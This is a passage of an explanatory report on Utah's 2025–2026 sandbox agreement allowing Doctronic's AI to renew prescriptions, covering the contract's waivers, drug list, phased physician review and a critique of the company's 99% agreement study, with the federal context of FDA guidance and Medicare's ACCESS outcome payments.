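# Utah's Doctronic prescription pilot and the US federal push toward AI care delivery in 2026

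## Who decides whether software may treat patients in the United States

On January 6, 2026, Utah announced that an artificial intelligence (AI) system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) called it the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. That winter, federal agencies also relaxed their rules for some medical software, opened a pilot for digital health devices, announced Medicare payments tied to patients' results, and launched a research program to build an AI that treats heart failure.

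No single authority in the United States decides whether software may treat patients. The states license the people who practice medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls the sale of medical devices, Medicare chooses what to pay for, and research agencies fund products that do not yet exist. A company can get what it needs from one of these bodies and still be unable to proceed without approval or funding from another.

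### Licenses, devices, payment and research money

Each state's legislature defines the work that only physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other licensed professionals may do. A state agency, which in Utah is the Division of Professional Licensing, issues licenses, investigates complaints and can revoke licenses. Prescribing is part of this protected work, and federal law relies on state licensing by allowing pharmacies to supply a prescription drug only when a licensed practitioner has authorized it. These state laws have underpinned American medicine for more than a century, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

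Legislators wrote nearly all state laws on who may treat patients with people in mind. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles & Brady asks whether the usual statutory definitions of "prescriber" exclude an AI unless a legislature says otherwise. Oregon has addressed a narrower question by barring any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 1, 2026. Utah instead allowed AI prescription renewals through a regulatory sandbox, a program in which a state suspends specified rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision.

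The FDA regulates products. A surgeon needs a state license to operate, while the company that sells the scalpel answers to the FDA. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, likewise assigns medical practice to the states and devices marketed for diagnosis, treatment or prevention to the FDA. Software that decides on a prescription fits both categories, because a company markets it as a product and it performs an act that state law reserves for license holders. Whether the FDA has authority over Utah's pilot is disputed, but Utah can waive only its own rules either way.

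The FDA judges whether a device is safe and effective, but Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, applies its own test. It covers an item or service only if it is reasonable and necessary for the people it insures and belongs to a benefit category that Congress has told it to cover. Most of Medicare's payments for outpatient care go to licensed professionals and facilities for particular services, so a company whose software treats people on its own may have every permission it needs and still be unable to bill Medicare. Doctronic initially charged patients $4 for each renewal, according to Dinsmore. Medicare's ACCESS program, announced in December 2025, offers another route to payment because it pays for measured improvement or control in chronic disease.

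Research agencies can fund medical software but can't authorize its use. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), created in 2022, funds medical projects too risky for most companies and too applied for most academic grants. It can pay a team to build and test an AI that adjusts heart-failure drugs, as its ADVOCATE program aims to do, but the team would still need the FDA's permission to sell the result.

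The FDA, ARPA-H and the agency that runs Medicare all belong to the US Department of Health and Human Services. In December 2025 the department asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. Dinsmore notes that it asked specifically about its regulatory, payment and research powers. It did not list licensing because it does not license doctors. A federal effort to have software treat patients on its own therefore depends on the states for at least licensing.

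### How an ordinary renewal works

A prescription is an order to a pharmacy that lists the drug, dose, quantity and number of refills. Suppose a doctor prescribes 90 tablets of the blood-pressure drug lisinopril, one a day, with three refills. The patient collects the first 90 tablets, then returns for 90 more three times over the following year. The pharmacy can supply these refills without asking the doctor, who has already authorized them. To keep taking lisinopril after the third refill, the patient needs a renewal, which is a new authorization for a drug already prescribed. Ordinarily, only someone with the power to prescribe can give one.

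Doctronic's system handles prescription renewals, which many people call refills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the state's sandbox, also calls them refills in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The difference matters because a renewal is a new decision, whereas a refill carries out one that a clinician has already made. The Utah Department of Commerce says renewals account for roughly 80% of all medication activity.

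The process usually starts when a patient's request or a pharmacy's electronic message joins a queue at the doctor's practice. A nurse or assistant may look up the date of the last visit and any overdue tests. A physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant then approves the request, changes the dose, refuses, or asks the patient to come in first. Whoever approves it signs electronically, and the order goes to the pharmacy under that person's name.

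People disagree about how much thought goes into signing a prescription renewal. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), eight of whose eleven members are physicians, wrote that every renewal calls for checking whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared, and whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, the board warned, patients may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years.

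A full medical record can reveal problems with a prescription that a list of past pharmacy purchases cannot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) gave examples in a May 6 memorandum. A blood test may show that the kidneys no longer clear the diabetes drug metformin properly. A recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder affects whether a patient should stay on a common type of antidepressant. A hospital discharge note may record that a doctor stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy's data.

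According to the same memorandum, ordinary practice often falls well short of this. In many primary care offices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review of recent tests or blood-pressure readings, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. The office had approved the Doctronic pilot, so it had some interest in presenting the human standard as low. It also conceded that precise national data on the depth of review are limited. The board described what ought to happen. Neither document measures how often hasty approvals harm patients, which would be the most useful figure for comparing software with a doctor.

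Before handing over the drug, the pharmacist does a separate check, which normally covers the patient's identity, the dose, allergies, and interactions with other medicines the pharmacy has supplied. A pharmacist who has doubts can call the prescriber or decline to dispense. A person quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist seeing a patient in person can also take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, which Doctronic's system cannot do.

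Utah lets pharmacists dispense an emergency supply of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's involvement if the patient currently takes the drug and the pharmacy has it on file. The supply can be for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Most states have a similar rule for when the pharmacist has tried and failed to reach the prescriber. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites the rule as a precedent for making renewal decisions with limited information. The office acknowledged that the comparison is weaker because the pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may have known them for years. The emergency supply is also temporary, whereas a 90-day renewal can be one in a long series.

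When a renewal goes wrong, the licensing authority can discipline the prescriber, up to revoking the license, and the patient can sue for malpractice. To win, the patient must show that the prescriber owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent colleague, and so caused an injury. An employer may share the liability, and a pharmacist who dispenses the wrong drug or misses an obvious danger can also face both kinds of proceeding.

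Software has no license that can be revoked and cannot be sued, so responsibility for its actions has to fall on people and companies. In Utah's prescribing pilots, an overseeing physician's license covers every order, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. This gives patients someone to sue but leaves open what a court would expect of a physician who never saw the case.

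### Devices, premarket authorization and enforcement discretion

US law defines a medical device as a product, including software, intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. (A product that works mainly by chemical action in the body is a drug.) Whether a product is a device depends mostly on its intended use, which the FDA judges largely by what the maker claims. A phone app that reads the pulse to detect an irregular heartbeat is a device, but one that counts steps to encourage exercise is not. Congress has excluded some software from the definition, including certain programs that support a clinician's decisions.

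Premarket authorization is the FDA's permission to sell a device, given after it reviews evidence. Many low-risk devices do not need it. For the rest, the FDA requires more evidence for riskier and more novel devices. The maker of a device much like one already on sale must show that the two are similar, while the maker of a high-risk device must normally supply clinical proof that it is safe and effective. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. In the company's test on 900 primary care patients, it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without. IDx-DR gives its result without a specialist reading the image, so software has been reaching medical conclusions on its own for several years. However, it only refers patients to an eye doctor or advises them to come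 back in a year, and does not prescribe treatment.

Enforcement discretion is an agency's announced choice not to enforce a rule that still applies. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA said it did not intend to object if companies distributed certain apps for treating depression, insomnia and other psychiatric conditions without the usual premarket step, although the apps were still legally devices. Such a policy lets companies move faster but gives them little security, because the agency can withdraw it. Utah's sandbox gives firmer relief, but only from state rules. A signed agreement changes how a named rule applies to a named company until a set date, though the state can end it early.

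### Software that advises and software that acts

The systems behind these programs rely to varying degrees on language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With further training, a language model can answer questions, summarize a medical record or conduct an interview. Its answers come from statistical patterns learned in training and from what the user supplies, and they can read smoothly even when they are wrong.

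An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to choose and carry out actions, often many in a row. The program connects the model to tools, such as a pharmacy database or an ordering system. The model selects a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model selects the next step. In a renewal, an agent might look up past purchases, ask about side effects, detect a conflict between the two, and pass the case to a doctor. Developers usually add fixed rules that apply whatever the model selects, such as a block on all controlled substances.

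The last step before something happens to the patient matters most for the law. Suppose the software classifies a lisinopril renewal as safe. If a physician must approve the renewal before the order reaches the pharmacy, the software advises and a licensed person makes the decision. If the order goes straight to the pharmacy, the software acts alone, even if a physician reviews a sample of its decisions the following month. The code may be identical in both cases. Utah's renewal pilots are designed to move from the first case to the second. A physician initially reviews every order, and a company that meets its targets may then, with the state's approval, let the AI send orders directly.

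A physician's name stays on the order at every stage. The physician signs "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system," according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In the later stage, a physician approves a procedure in advance and the software applies it to patients the physician may not know of. This is similar to a standing order, which lets nurses give flu vaccines without asking a doctor about each patient, but nurses are licensed and have professional duties. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical license to "something that is not human." Bressman does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as demanding as those for doctors.

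The American Medical Association would rather have AI advise doctors than act alone. A doctor who reviews the patient's record carefully can catch the software's errors, but one who clears fifty requests in a morning may approve whatever it suggests. If human review is often this rushed, letting the software act alone reduces safety less than it appears to, and the case for keeping a doctor involved rests more on having someone to hold responsible.

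### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

- **March 2024:** Utah's governor signs the law creating the Office of AI Policy, as reported in StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab*.
- **July 8, 2024:** The office opens in Salt Lake City, according to TechBuzz News (2024).
- **December 2, 2024:** The office announces its first sandbox agreement, with the teen mental wellness company ElizaChat.
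- **September 2025:** Senator Ted Cruz introduces the SANDBOX Act, a bill for a federal sandbox, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.
- **October 2025:** Utah and Doctronic sign their agreement, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.
- **December 2025:** Doctronic's renewal service goes live in Utah, according to Deseret News (2026).
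- **December 2025:** Medicare announces ACCESS, and the FDA announces its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices.
- **December 2025:** The White House issues an executive order against state AI laws that obstruct a uniform national framework.
- **December 2025:** The Department of Health and Human Services asks for comments on AI in clinical care.
- **January 6, 2026:** Utah announces the Doctronic pilot.
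- **January 2026:** The FDA issues new guidance on decision support software and wearables.
- **January 2026:** ARPA-H announces ADVOCATE.
- **March 18, 2026:** Utah's governor signs H.B. 320, which amends the sandbox law, according to the Better Utah Institute.
- **April 2026:** News appears of a Utah pilot with Legion Health, covered in TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.
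- **April 20, 2026:** Utah's Medical Licensing Board calls for the Doctronic pilot's suspension.
- **May 6, 2026:** The Office of AI Policy recommends new conditions for the pilot.
- **October 5, 2026:** News breaks that Utah has approved Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.
- **October 5, 2026:** Utah presents agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, covered in Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).
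- **October 2026:** The Doctronic pilot's first 12-month term reaches its scheduled end.
- **November 30, 2026:** Deadline for the Office of AI Policy's annual report to the Utah Legislature.

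## Utah's sandbox and the agreement with Doctronic, 2024 to October 2025

Senate Bill 149, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), lets the state suspend a rule for a single company. Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss sponsored the bill, which took effect on May 1, 2024. Other parts of the bill make the law on AI stricter. A company that breaks consumer protection law cannot blame its AI as a defense. Anyone who provides a licensed service must tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, and must still meet the occupation's licensing requirements when using AI. A company whose AI renewed prescriptions on its own would violate those licensing requirements unless it had an exception.

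The same bill created a way to get one. It set up the Office of AI Policy and a "learning laboratory", a program for studying AI products and advising legislators on which rules to change. Through the program, the office can sign a mitigation agreement that relaxes specific rules while a company tests its product. The agency that enforces those rules must also sign, which for medical licensing is the Division of Professional Licensing.

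An applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that it has a plan to monitor and reduce risks, and that the test is suitably limited. It must also show "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". This is a low standard, since the benefits need only be possible. That makes sense for a program meant to gather evidence, but it leaves patients relying heavily on the safeguards in each agreement.

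The law allows the office to consult outside experts but does not require it to. Zach Boyd, the office's director, and Mark Steinagel, the licensing division's director, later wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the Doctronic plan before launch and that many of their suggestions were added to it. Their letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), does not name the reviewers or list the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the review was.

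The 2024 bill was also vague about how far the office could waive existing rules. It defined regulatory mitigation as restitution to users, time to correct a violation, reduced fines and "other terms" suited to the technology. Only a separate clause, on requirements "not expressly waived or modified", implied that an agreement could waive a rule altogether. Legislators made this power explicit in 2026, and under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* an agreement now permits a company to use AI despite a law or rule that might impede that use.

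Utah's first sandbox company, ElizaChat, received much narrower relief than Doctronic, whose agreement allowed its software to do licensed work intentionally. ElizaChat got 30 days to correct the problem if its app for teenagers accidentally held conversations that only a licensed therapist may hold, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. A later agreement covered Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose certain dental conditions, the National Law Review reported.

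### The contract

Boyd and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, signed on October 23, 2025. Steinagel signed on October 24, and the agreement took effect that day. The signed document is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). It consists of a contract and three schedules. Schedule A lists the rules the state relaxed, Schedule B describes how the service works, and Schedule C names the drugs.

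The agreement runs for 12 months. Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 more months, but it must do so at least 30 days before the term ends, and the office must decide before the term expires. These limits match the 2024 law, but the 2026 amendments allow up to two extensions. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company loses its protection as soon as one notifies the other. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations and cannot offer an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement becomes void and the licensing division can take its usual enforcement action against the company.

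Doctronic must send the office a monthly report with the number of renewal requests that the AI accepted and denied, the number of each that a physician reviewed, and separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials. The company must also supply its physicians' observations, a random selection of cases with identifying details removed, and any complaints. A final report is due within 30 days of the agreement's end.

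The rules on reporting harm are weaker. Doctronic must report an adverse health outcome from a renewal if it "becomes aware" of one, but the contract does not require it to contact patients afterward or check hospital records. A patient who ends up in an emergency room may never tell Doctronic, so a lack of reported injuries would be only modest evidence that none had occurred.

Before discussing a prescription, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use and share their data, and how they can complain to the state. It may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even with names removed. It needs the office's written approval to mention the agreement in promotional material. The contract states that Utah is not endorsing the product.

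### What the licensing division agreed not to enforce

Schedule A first allows Doctronic's AI, during the agreement's term, to authorize a pharmacist licensed in Utah to renew a Utah resident's verified prescription. In most of the rest, the licensing division promises not to act against the company or its prescribers as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement.

The division's main promise concerns unlicensed practice and prescribing, which the Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* section forbids. The section's 2026 wording makes a person strictly liable for each violation in proceedings the division brings, so good intentions are no defense. Without the promise, Doctronic could have faced a separate violation for every order its AI sent.

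Schedule A also protects the named prescriber, the clinician whose name appears on the order. The division will not discipline clinicians merely for relying on the AI and lending their names to its renewals. This covers unprofessional conduct as well as unlicensed practice, and so includes the rule against prescribing without enough information to establish a diagnosis and rule out dangers. (Two of the statutes in the clause carry the wrong title number, though the links attached to them lead to the right ones.)

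The protection applies only to a prescriber who "does not interact directly with a patient or other health care provider". A physician who speaks to a patient after an escalation is subject to the usual standards. Read literally, the clause also excludes a named prescriber who takes a pharmacist's call about an order, which gives the company a reason to have someone else answer. The clause seems written for the later stages of the pilot, when orders go out under the name of someone who has not seen the case. It fits poorly with the early part, when a physician examines and approves each order.

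Under Schedule A, the agency that enforces the licensing standards for the responsible professionals has agreed not to apply them to this role, although the standards remain law. That agreement is hard to reconcile with the public FAQ from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which describes the standards as "untouched".

Telehealth law was another obstacle because it was written for providers that are licensed people or facilities. Under the Utah Code's *Scope of telehealth practice*, a provider must establish a relationship with the patient, take a clinical history and make a diagnosis before prescribing. Nobody may prescribe based solely on an online questionnaire, an email or a medical history compiled by the patient. Schedule A treats Doctronic's AI as meeting these requirements if it follows the steps in Schedule B. Schedule A also drops the requirement for an active license.

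One exemption frees Doctronic's AI from the usual requirement that telehealth providers create and keep patients' records and make them available to patients. The company must still log every decision point for others to review, so the state still has evidence. But patients lose a legal way to get a record of why the software approved or refused a drug.

Several telehealth duties remain. The AI has to meet the same standards of practice as ordinary health care and be available for follow-up. Under Schedule A, a report must still go to the patient's regular provider within two weeks, unless the patient objects. A family doctor could learn from this report that a drug they meant to stop has been renewed. But the step-by-step description of the service in Schedule B doesn't include sending it.

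Only the licensing division gave up enforcement powers. The contract preserves the legal remedies of patients, other members of the public and the rest of the state government. Doctronic must cover any claims against the office or the division that arise from the pilot. It remains subject to all federal law and must obtain any federal permission it needs.

The October 2025 contract does not mention the insurance that Utah's FAQ lists as a condition of its pilots. It only requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources", and a right to sue is worth less if the defendant cannot pay. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, Boyd's later slide deck for the medical board, lists changes to the terms and conditions "to clarify liability", which suggests that the original terms left some doubt.

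### From request to pharmacy

Schedule B of the contract is Doctronic's proposal, which the parties made binding. It mixes specific duties with sales material. Doctronic describes its product as the world's best AI health assistant and reports more than 14 million chats since September 2023. The company's main service is a free, anonymous chat about symptoms, after which a user can pay $39 for a video visit with a doctor.

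Doctronic argues for automating renewals by citing a shortage of doctors and patients who stop taking their medicine. Its proposal cites a newspaper report that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The company also cites estimates that when patients don't take prescribed drugs, it costs $100 billion to $300 billion a year in direct health spending nationally. Renewals can address only part of that cost, since many people stop a drug because of its price or side effects, or because they feel well.

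To request a renewal, the patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside company, probably CLEAR or ID.me, that meets a federal standard for online identity checks. The check is also meant to stop people from opening several accounts to collect extra supplies. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, dose and prescribing details and compares the patient's name with the verified identity. If it cannot read the label or match the name, the system rejects the request and gives the patient an email address for technical support. It does not pass the case to a clinician, so a patient who is running out of medication has to find help elsewhere.

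After verifying the label, the system obtains the patient's dispensing record through Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data between pharmacies and health care providers. It checks the record for a more recent prescription than the one in the photograph. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it must pass the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

The AI then interviews the patient in eight parts:

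1. the drug's exact name, dose, frequency and how the patient takes it
2. the condition it treats
3. whether it is working
4. new side effects or changes in the patient's response
5. interactions with other medicines and supplements
6. recent illnesses, changes in chronic conditions, and whether the patient has had the necessary laboratory tests
7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the underlying condition

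These questions are sensible, but their weakness is that most of the answers depend on what the patient remembers and understands. The photograph and the dispensing record can confirm what the patient has been taking. The AI asks whether the patient has had a blood test, but Schedule B does not require it to see the result. The Utah Department of Commerce defended this arrangement in its May 6 memorandum by pointing to the limited records behind many ordinary renewals.

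After the interview, the system compares the case with clinical guidelines. If it classifies a renewal as appropriate, it can authorize a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply at the patient's chosen pharmacy. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change the treatment plan. It refers cases to a physician if they fall outside the guidelines, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication from the drug. Schedule B mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for these referrals but does not specify them.

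Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that an order came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. A patient can renew each drug only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician in person or by telehealth. Under Schedule B, the limit depends on the accepted standard of care for each drug.

### Two lisinopril patients

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has taken 10 milligrams of lisinopril a day for three years and has no refills left. She verifies her identity and photographs the bottle. Her dispensing record shows the same dose, last supplied 85 days ago. In the interview, she says she takes the drug for high blood pressure and her home readings are normal. She has no cough or facial swelling, which are known side effects. She has not started a potassium supplement or another drug that could interact, and she had her kidney function and potassium tested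 in the spring. Nothing in these answers conflicts with the guidelines, so the AI approves another 90 days. Early in the pilot, a physician must agree before the order goes to her pharmacy, but later it goes there directly.

She could answer every question honestly and still be at risk. If the spring test showed high potassium and she had not read her doctor's message about it, she would report that she had the test, and the system would have no sign of the problem. A physician with her full record could see the result, but Schedule B does not require Doctronic's reviewing physician to obtain it.

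Suppose a man submits a photograph of a bottle labeled 10 milligrams, but his dispensing record shows that a pharmacy supplied 20-milligram tablets six weeks ago. His doctor may have raised the dose, and he may have photographed an old bottle by mistake. Or he may have tried the higher dose, felt dizzy and gone back to the old tablets. The AI is not allowed to choose between the two doses and must pass the case to a clinician, who can question him or contact his doctor.

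The check works here because a pharmacy dispensed the new tablets. If his doctor had told him by phone to take two of the 10-milligram tablets, or to stop the drug, the dispensing record would not show the change. The system would pick it up only if he mentioned it in the interview.

### The 192 drugs

Schedule C is a formulary of 192 drugs that gives each drug's class and one or two conditions it treats. Nearly half are for inflammation and pain or for the heart and circulation. The list includes some of the country's most common long-term medicines, such as atorvastatin for cholesterol, metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. It also includes vitamins, melatonin and other products sold without a prescription.

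Schedule B excludes controlled substances, which federal law restricts because of their potential for abuse. On its *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* page, Doctronic says that the list also leaves out injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics, and that independent pharmacists reviewed it. Warfarin, lithium and digoxin are also absent. Small changes in their blood levels can be dangerous, and doctors usually monitor them with blood tests.

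Some of the drugs left on the list carry serious risks. The blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban can cause serious bleeding, and doctors may need to adjust or stop them as a patient's kidney function declines. Spironolactone can raise potassium to dangerous levels, particularly in someone who also takes lisinopril. The original list also contained flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can lead to dependence. The state later removed both, but the medical board's objections to the formulary went beyond these two drugs.

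Schedule C does not give doses, forms or required tests. Ketorolac, for example, comes as tablets and as eye drops, but the list gives only the drug's name. The US label limits treatment with the tablets to five days, so a 90-day renewal would be a mistake. The formulary alone would not prevent that renewal. Doctronic's guidelines may well block it, but the published agreement does not contain them.

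### Three phases of physician review

The contract reduces physicians' involvement as the number of patients grows.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement with physicians; orders sent successfully |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
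| Three | All later patients | A sample of 5 to 10% each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time taken |

In phases one and two, physicians judge whether each decision was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate history, how well it screened for interactions, and how sound its reasoning was. Phase three adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system. Throughout the pilot, a language model also checks every conversation for errors and risky situations.

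In phase two, a physician may find an error only after the patient has started taking the tablets, and Schedule B sets no deadline for the review.

Schedule B lists the measures for each phase but sets no passing scores. It makes the move to phase two depend on the number of patients and does not mention a required agreement rate or a separate decision by the state. In their April 2026 letter, Boyd and Steinagel described a stricter arrangement, in which Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two begins. The office could still enforce that requirement because it can end the agreement at any time. But passing scores set in advance would have made it harder for either side to accept whatever result the pilot produced.

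If physicians found no dangerous approvals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they had still found none by the end of phase two, after 1,250 patients in total, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. Both figures assume that the reviewing physicians miss nothing and that later patients resemble the early ones.

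The second assumption is doubtful because the list has so many drugs. If 250 patients were spread evenly across it, there would be little more than one per drug. In practice, many would request the same few common medicines, and the AI could reach phase two without handling any requests for some of the riskier drugs.

The office later dealt with much of this problem. According to its FAQ, a group of medications now advances only after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. Schedule C sorts the drugs into nine classes. If the groups follow those classes, the whole formulary would need at least 2,250 prescriptions under advance review, and prescriptions for cholesterol drugs would not count toward the 250 needed for blood thinners.

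The monthly samples in phase three can show whether overall decision quality is declining, but they will miss most rare errors. If two of 1,000 renewals in a month were dangerous, a 5% sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 19% chance. In this phase, protection for an individual patient depends mostly on the AI's escalation rules and the pharmacist.

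The contract does not require the reviewing physicians to be independent of Doctronic, which has an interest in a high agreement rate. The state later added outside validation of the reported data, according to Boyd's slides.

### The study behind the 99% figure

Doctronic had not tested its renewal system on patients in Utah when it applied, so it offered a study of its AI in urgent care. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI with clinicians in 500 consecutive online visits during the first week of March 2025. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2%. Doctronic cited both figures in its proposal to Utah. Deseret News reported that by the launch in January 2026, the company was telling the public that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time.

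Hayat and colleagues submitted the paper to a public repository on June 27, 2025, about four months before Pavelle, one of the authors, signed the agreement with Utah. All eight authors own shares in Doctronic.

Each patient first chatted with the AI by text, typically for about eight minutes. The AI then wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician received this note before seeing the patient by video and wrote a separate one. Clinicians could use the AI's work or ignore it, but some of the agreement the study found may be due to their having received the AI's note. The authors acknowledge this problem and recommend testing clinicians who have not seen the note.

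A language model from OpenAI judged whether the two notes matched, without being told which one came from the AI. People checked a random selection of notes while the team was developing the instructions. For treatment plans, the model assessed whether the two were consistent and safe, allowing for minor differences. It also rated from 0 to 10 how similarly a clinician would understand the case from each note. The average was 6.1, a much weaker result than the 99.2% figure.

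One of the paper's examples shows how different two treatment plans could be and still count as a match. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI thought a viral infection most likely and suggested a strep test, with antibiotics only if it came back positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep throat, diagnosed the woman with it too and decided to treat it. The model counted the plans as matching. Both may have been reasonable, but the woman would have started treatment for strep under the clinician's plan and waited for a test under the AI's.

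A physician then reviewed 97 cases in which the model had found different leading diagnoses. (By the paper's totals, there should have been 95.) The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9. In 36, the diagnoses were actually the same, and the other 17 had no clear answer. This favors the AI, but it is one person's judgment, and the physician could recognize the AI's notes by their style. Nobody followed the patients to find out which diagnoses were right. The paper describes its results as showing "agreement, not accuracy", but its conclusion goes further and describes the AI as able to assess patients safely on its own.

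The study provides some evidence that the AI can take a medical history and propose reasonable care for common complaints, but much less evidence about renewals. The most frequent diagnoses were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, which involve working out why someone has just fallen ill. A renewal usually starts with a known diagnosis and a drug the patient already takes. The dangers are a dose that has changed, a new interaction, failing kidneys or an overdue test. The researchers did not test whether the AI could spot these, or whether it could read a pill bottle and reconcile it with a dispensing record. A clinician also saw every patient in the study, a safeguard that the later phases in Utah remove.

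High agreement is also easier with renewals, because most requests are probably safe to approve. If 95 of every 100 were safe, a program that approved everything would match a careful physician's decisions 95% of the time while also approving all five unsafe requests.

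## Medicare's ACCESS payments for outcomes in chronic disease, from December 2025

Medicare's ACCESS program (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) pays companies partly according to patients' blood pressure, weight, pain and other measures of health. Utah's contract with Doctronic, by contrast, tracks how often physicians agree with the AI but not whether patients get healthier. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced ACCESS on December 1, 2025, according to *CMS ACCESS Model*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The program is a 10-year experiment by CMS's Innovation Center, which tests new ways of paying for care.

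### Why Medicare rarely paid for software-led care

Original Medicare, which the government runs itself, mostly pays providers a fee for each service, claimed with a billing code. A program that reads a patient's blood pressure every morning and adjusts its advice involves no visit to bill for. A company can ask for a new code, but according to CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, the central approval process can be slow and hard for innovators to use.

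Medicare already had codes for some digital care, such as setting up certain remote monitoring equipment and supplying some digital mental health treatments. The fees for these services are the same whether or not the patient improves.

CMS could have loosened the time requirements in its existing billing codes so that software qualified, but it feared the cost. A nurse can make a limited number of calls in a day, while a program could contact every patient every hour and generate a fee each time. A fixed annual payment avoids this problem.

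Companies could also sell to Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to Original Medicare, or to accountable care organizations, which are groups of providers that can share in the savings if their patients cost Medicare less than expected. CMS argued that these buyers often picked only one vendor per condition. Some also struggled to work out how much one program had saved when patients were enrolled in several. The blogger techysurgeon, in *On JAMA's ACCESS Perspective*, thinks fee-for-service also influenced what companies built, since the fastest-growing AI products in health care improve billing rather than patients' health.

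### Who can join, and what counts as success

ACCESS started on July 5, 2026 and runs until June 30, 2036. It is voluntary and open nationwide. To take part, an organization must enroll in Medicare Part B, which covers outpatient care, and must not be a laboratory or an equipment supplier. A software company therefore has to become a health care provider or work with one. Organizations can apply before their enrollment is complete, and new groups can start every quarter from January 2027.

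To join ACCESS, patients must have Original Medicare and a qualifying condition. They sign up directly with a company, with or without a doctor's referral, and can leave or switch after 90 days. In the first year, CMS randomly assigns about one in ten patients who try to join to a control group, whose members keep their ordinary Medicare benefits but cannot enter the program for 12 months.

ACCESS has four tracks, each covering a group of related conditions. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the terms in the table below until the end of 2027. Systolic pressure is the higher of the two blood pressure numbers, LDL is a type of cholesterol, and HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months.

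| Track | Qualifying conditions | Main targets after 12 months | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, or at least two of: abnormal cholesterol, obesity or overweight with a large waist, prediabetes | Systolic pressure below 130 or down by 15; body mass index below 30 with no more than 5% weight gain, or 5% weight loss. With abnormal cholesterol, LDL below 100 or down by 30. With prediabetes, HbA1c below 6.5% | $360 | $180 |
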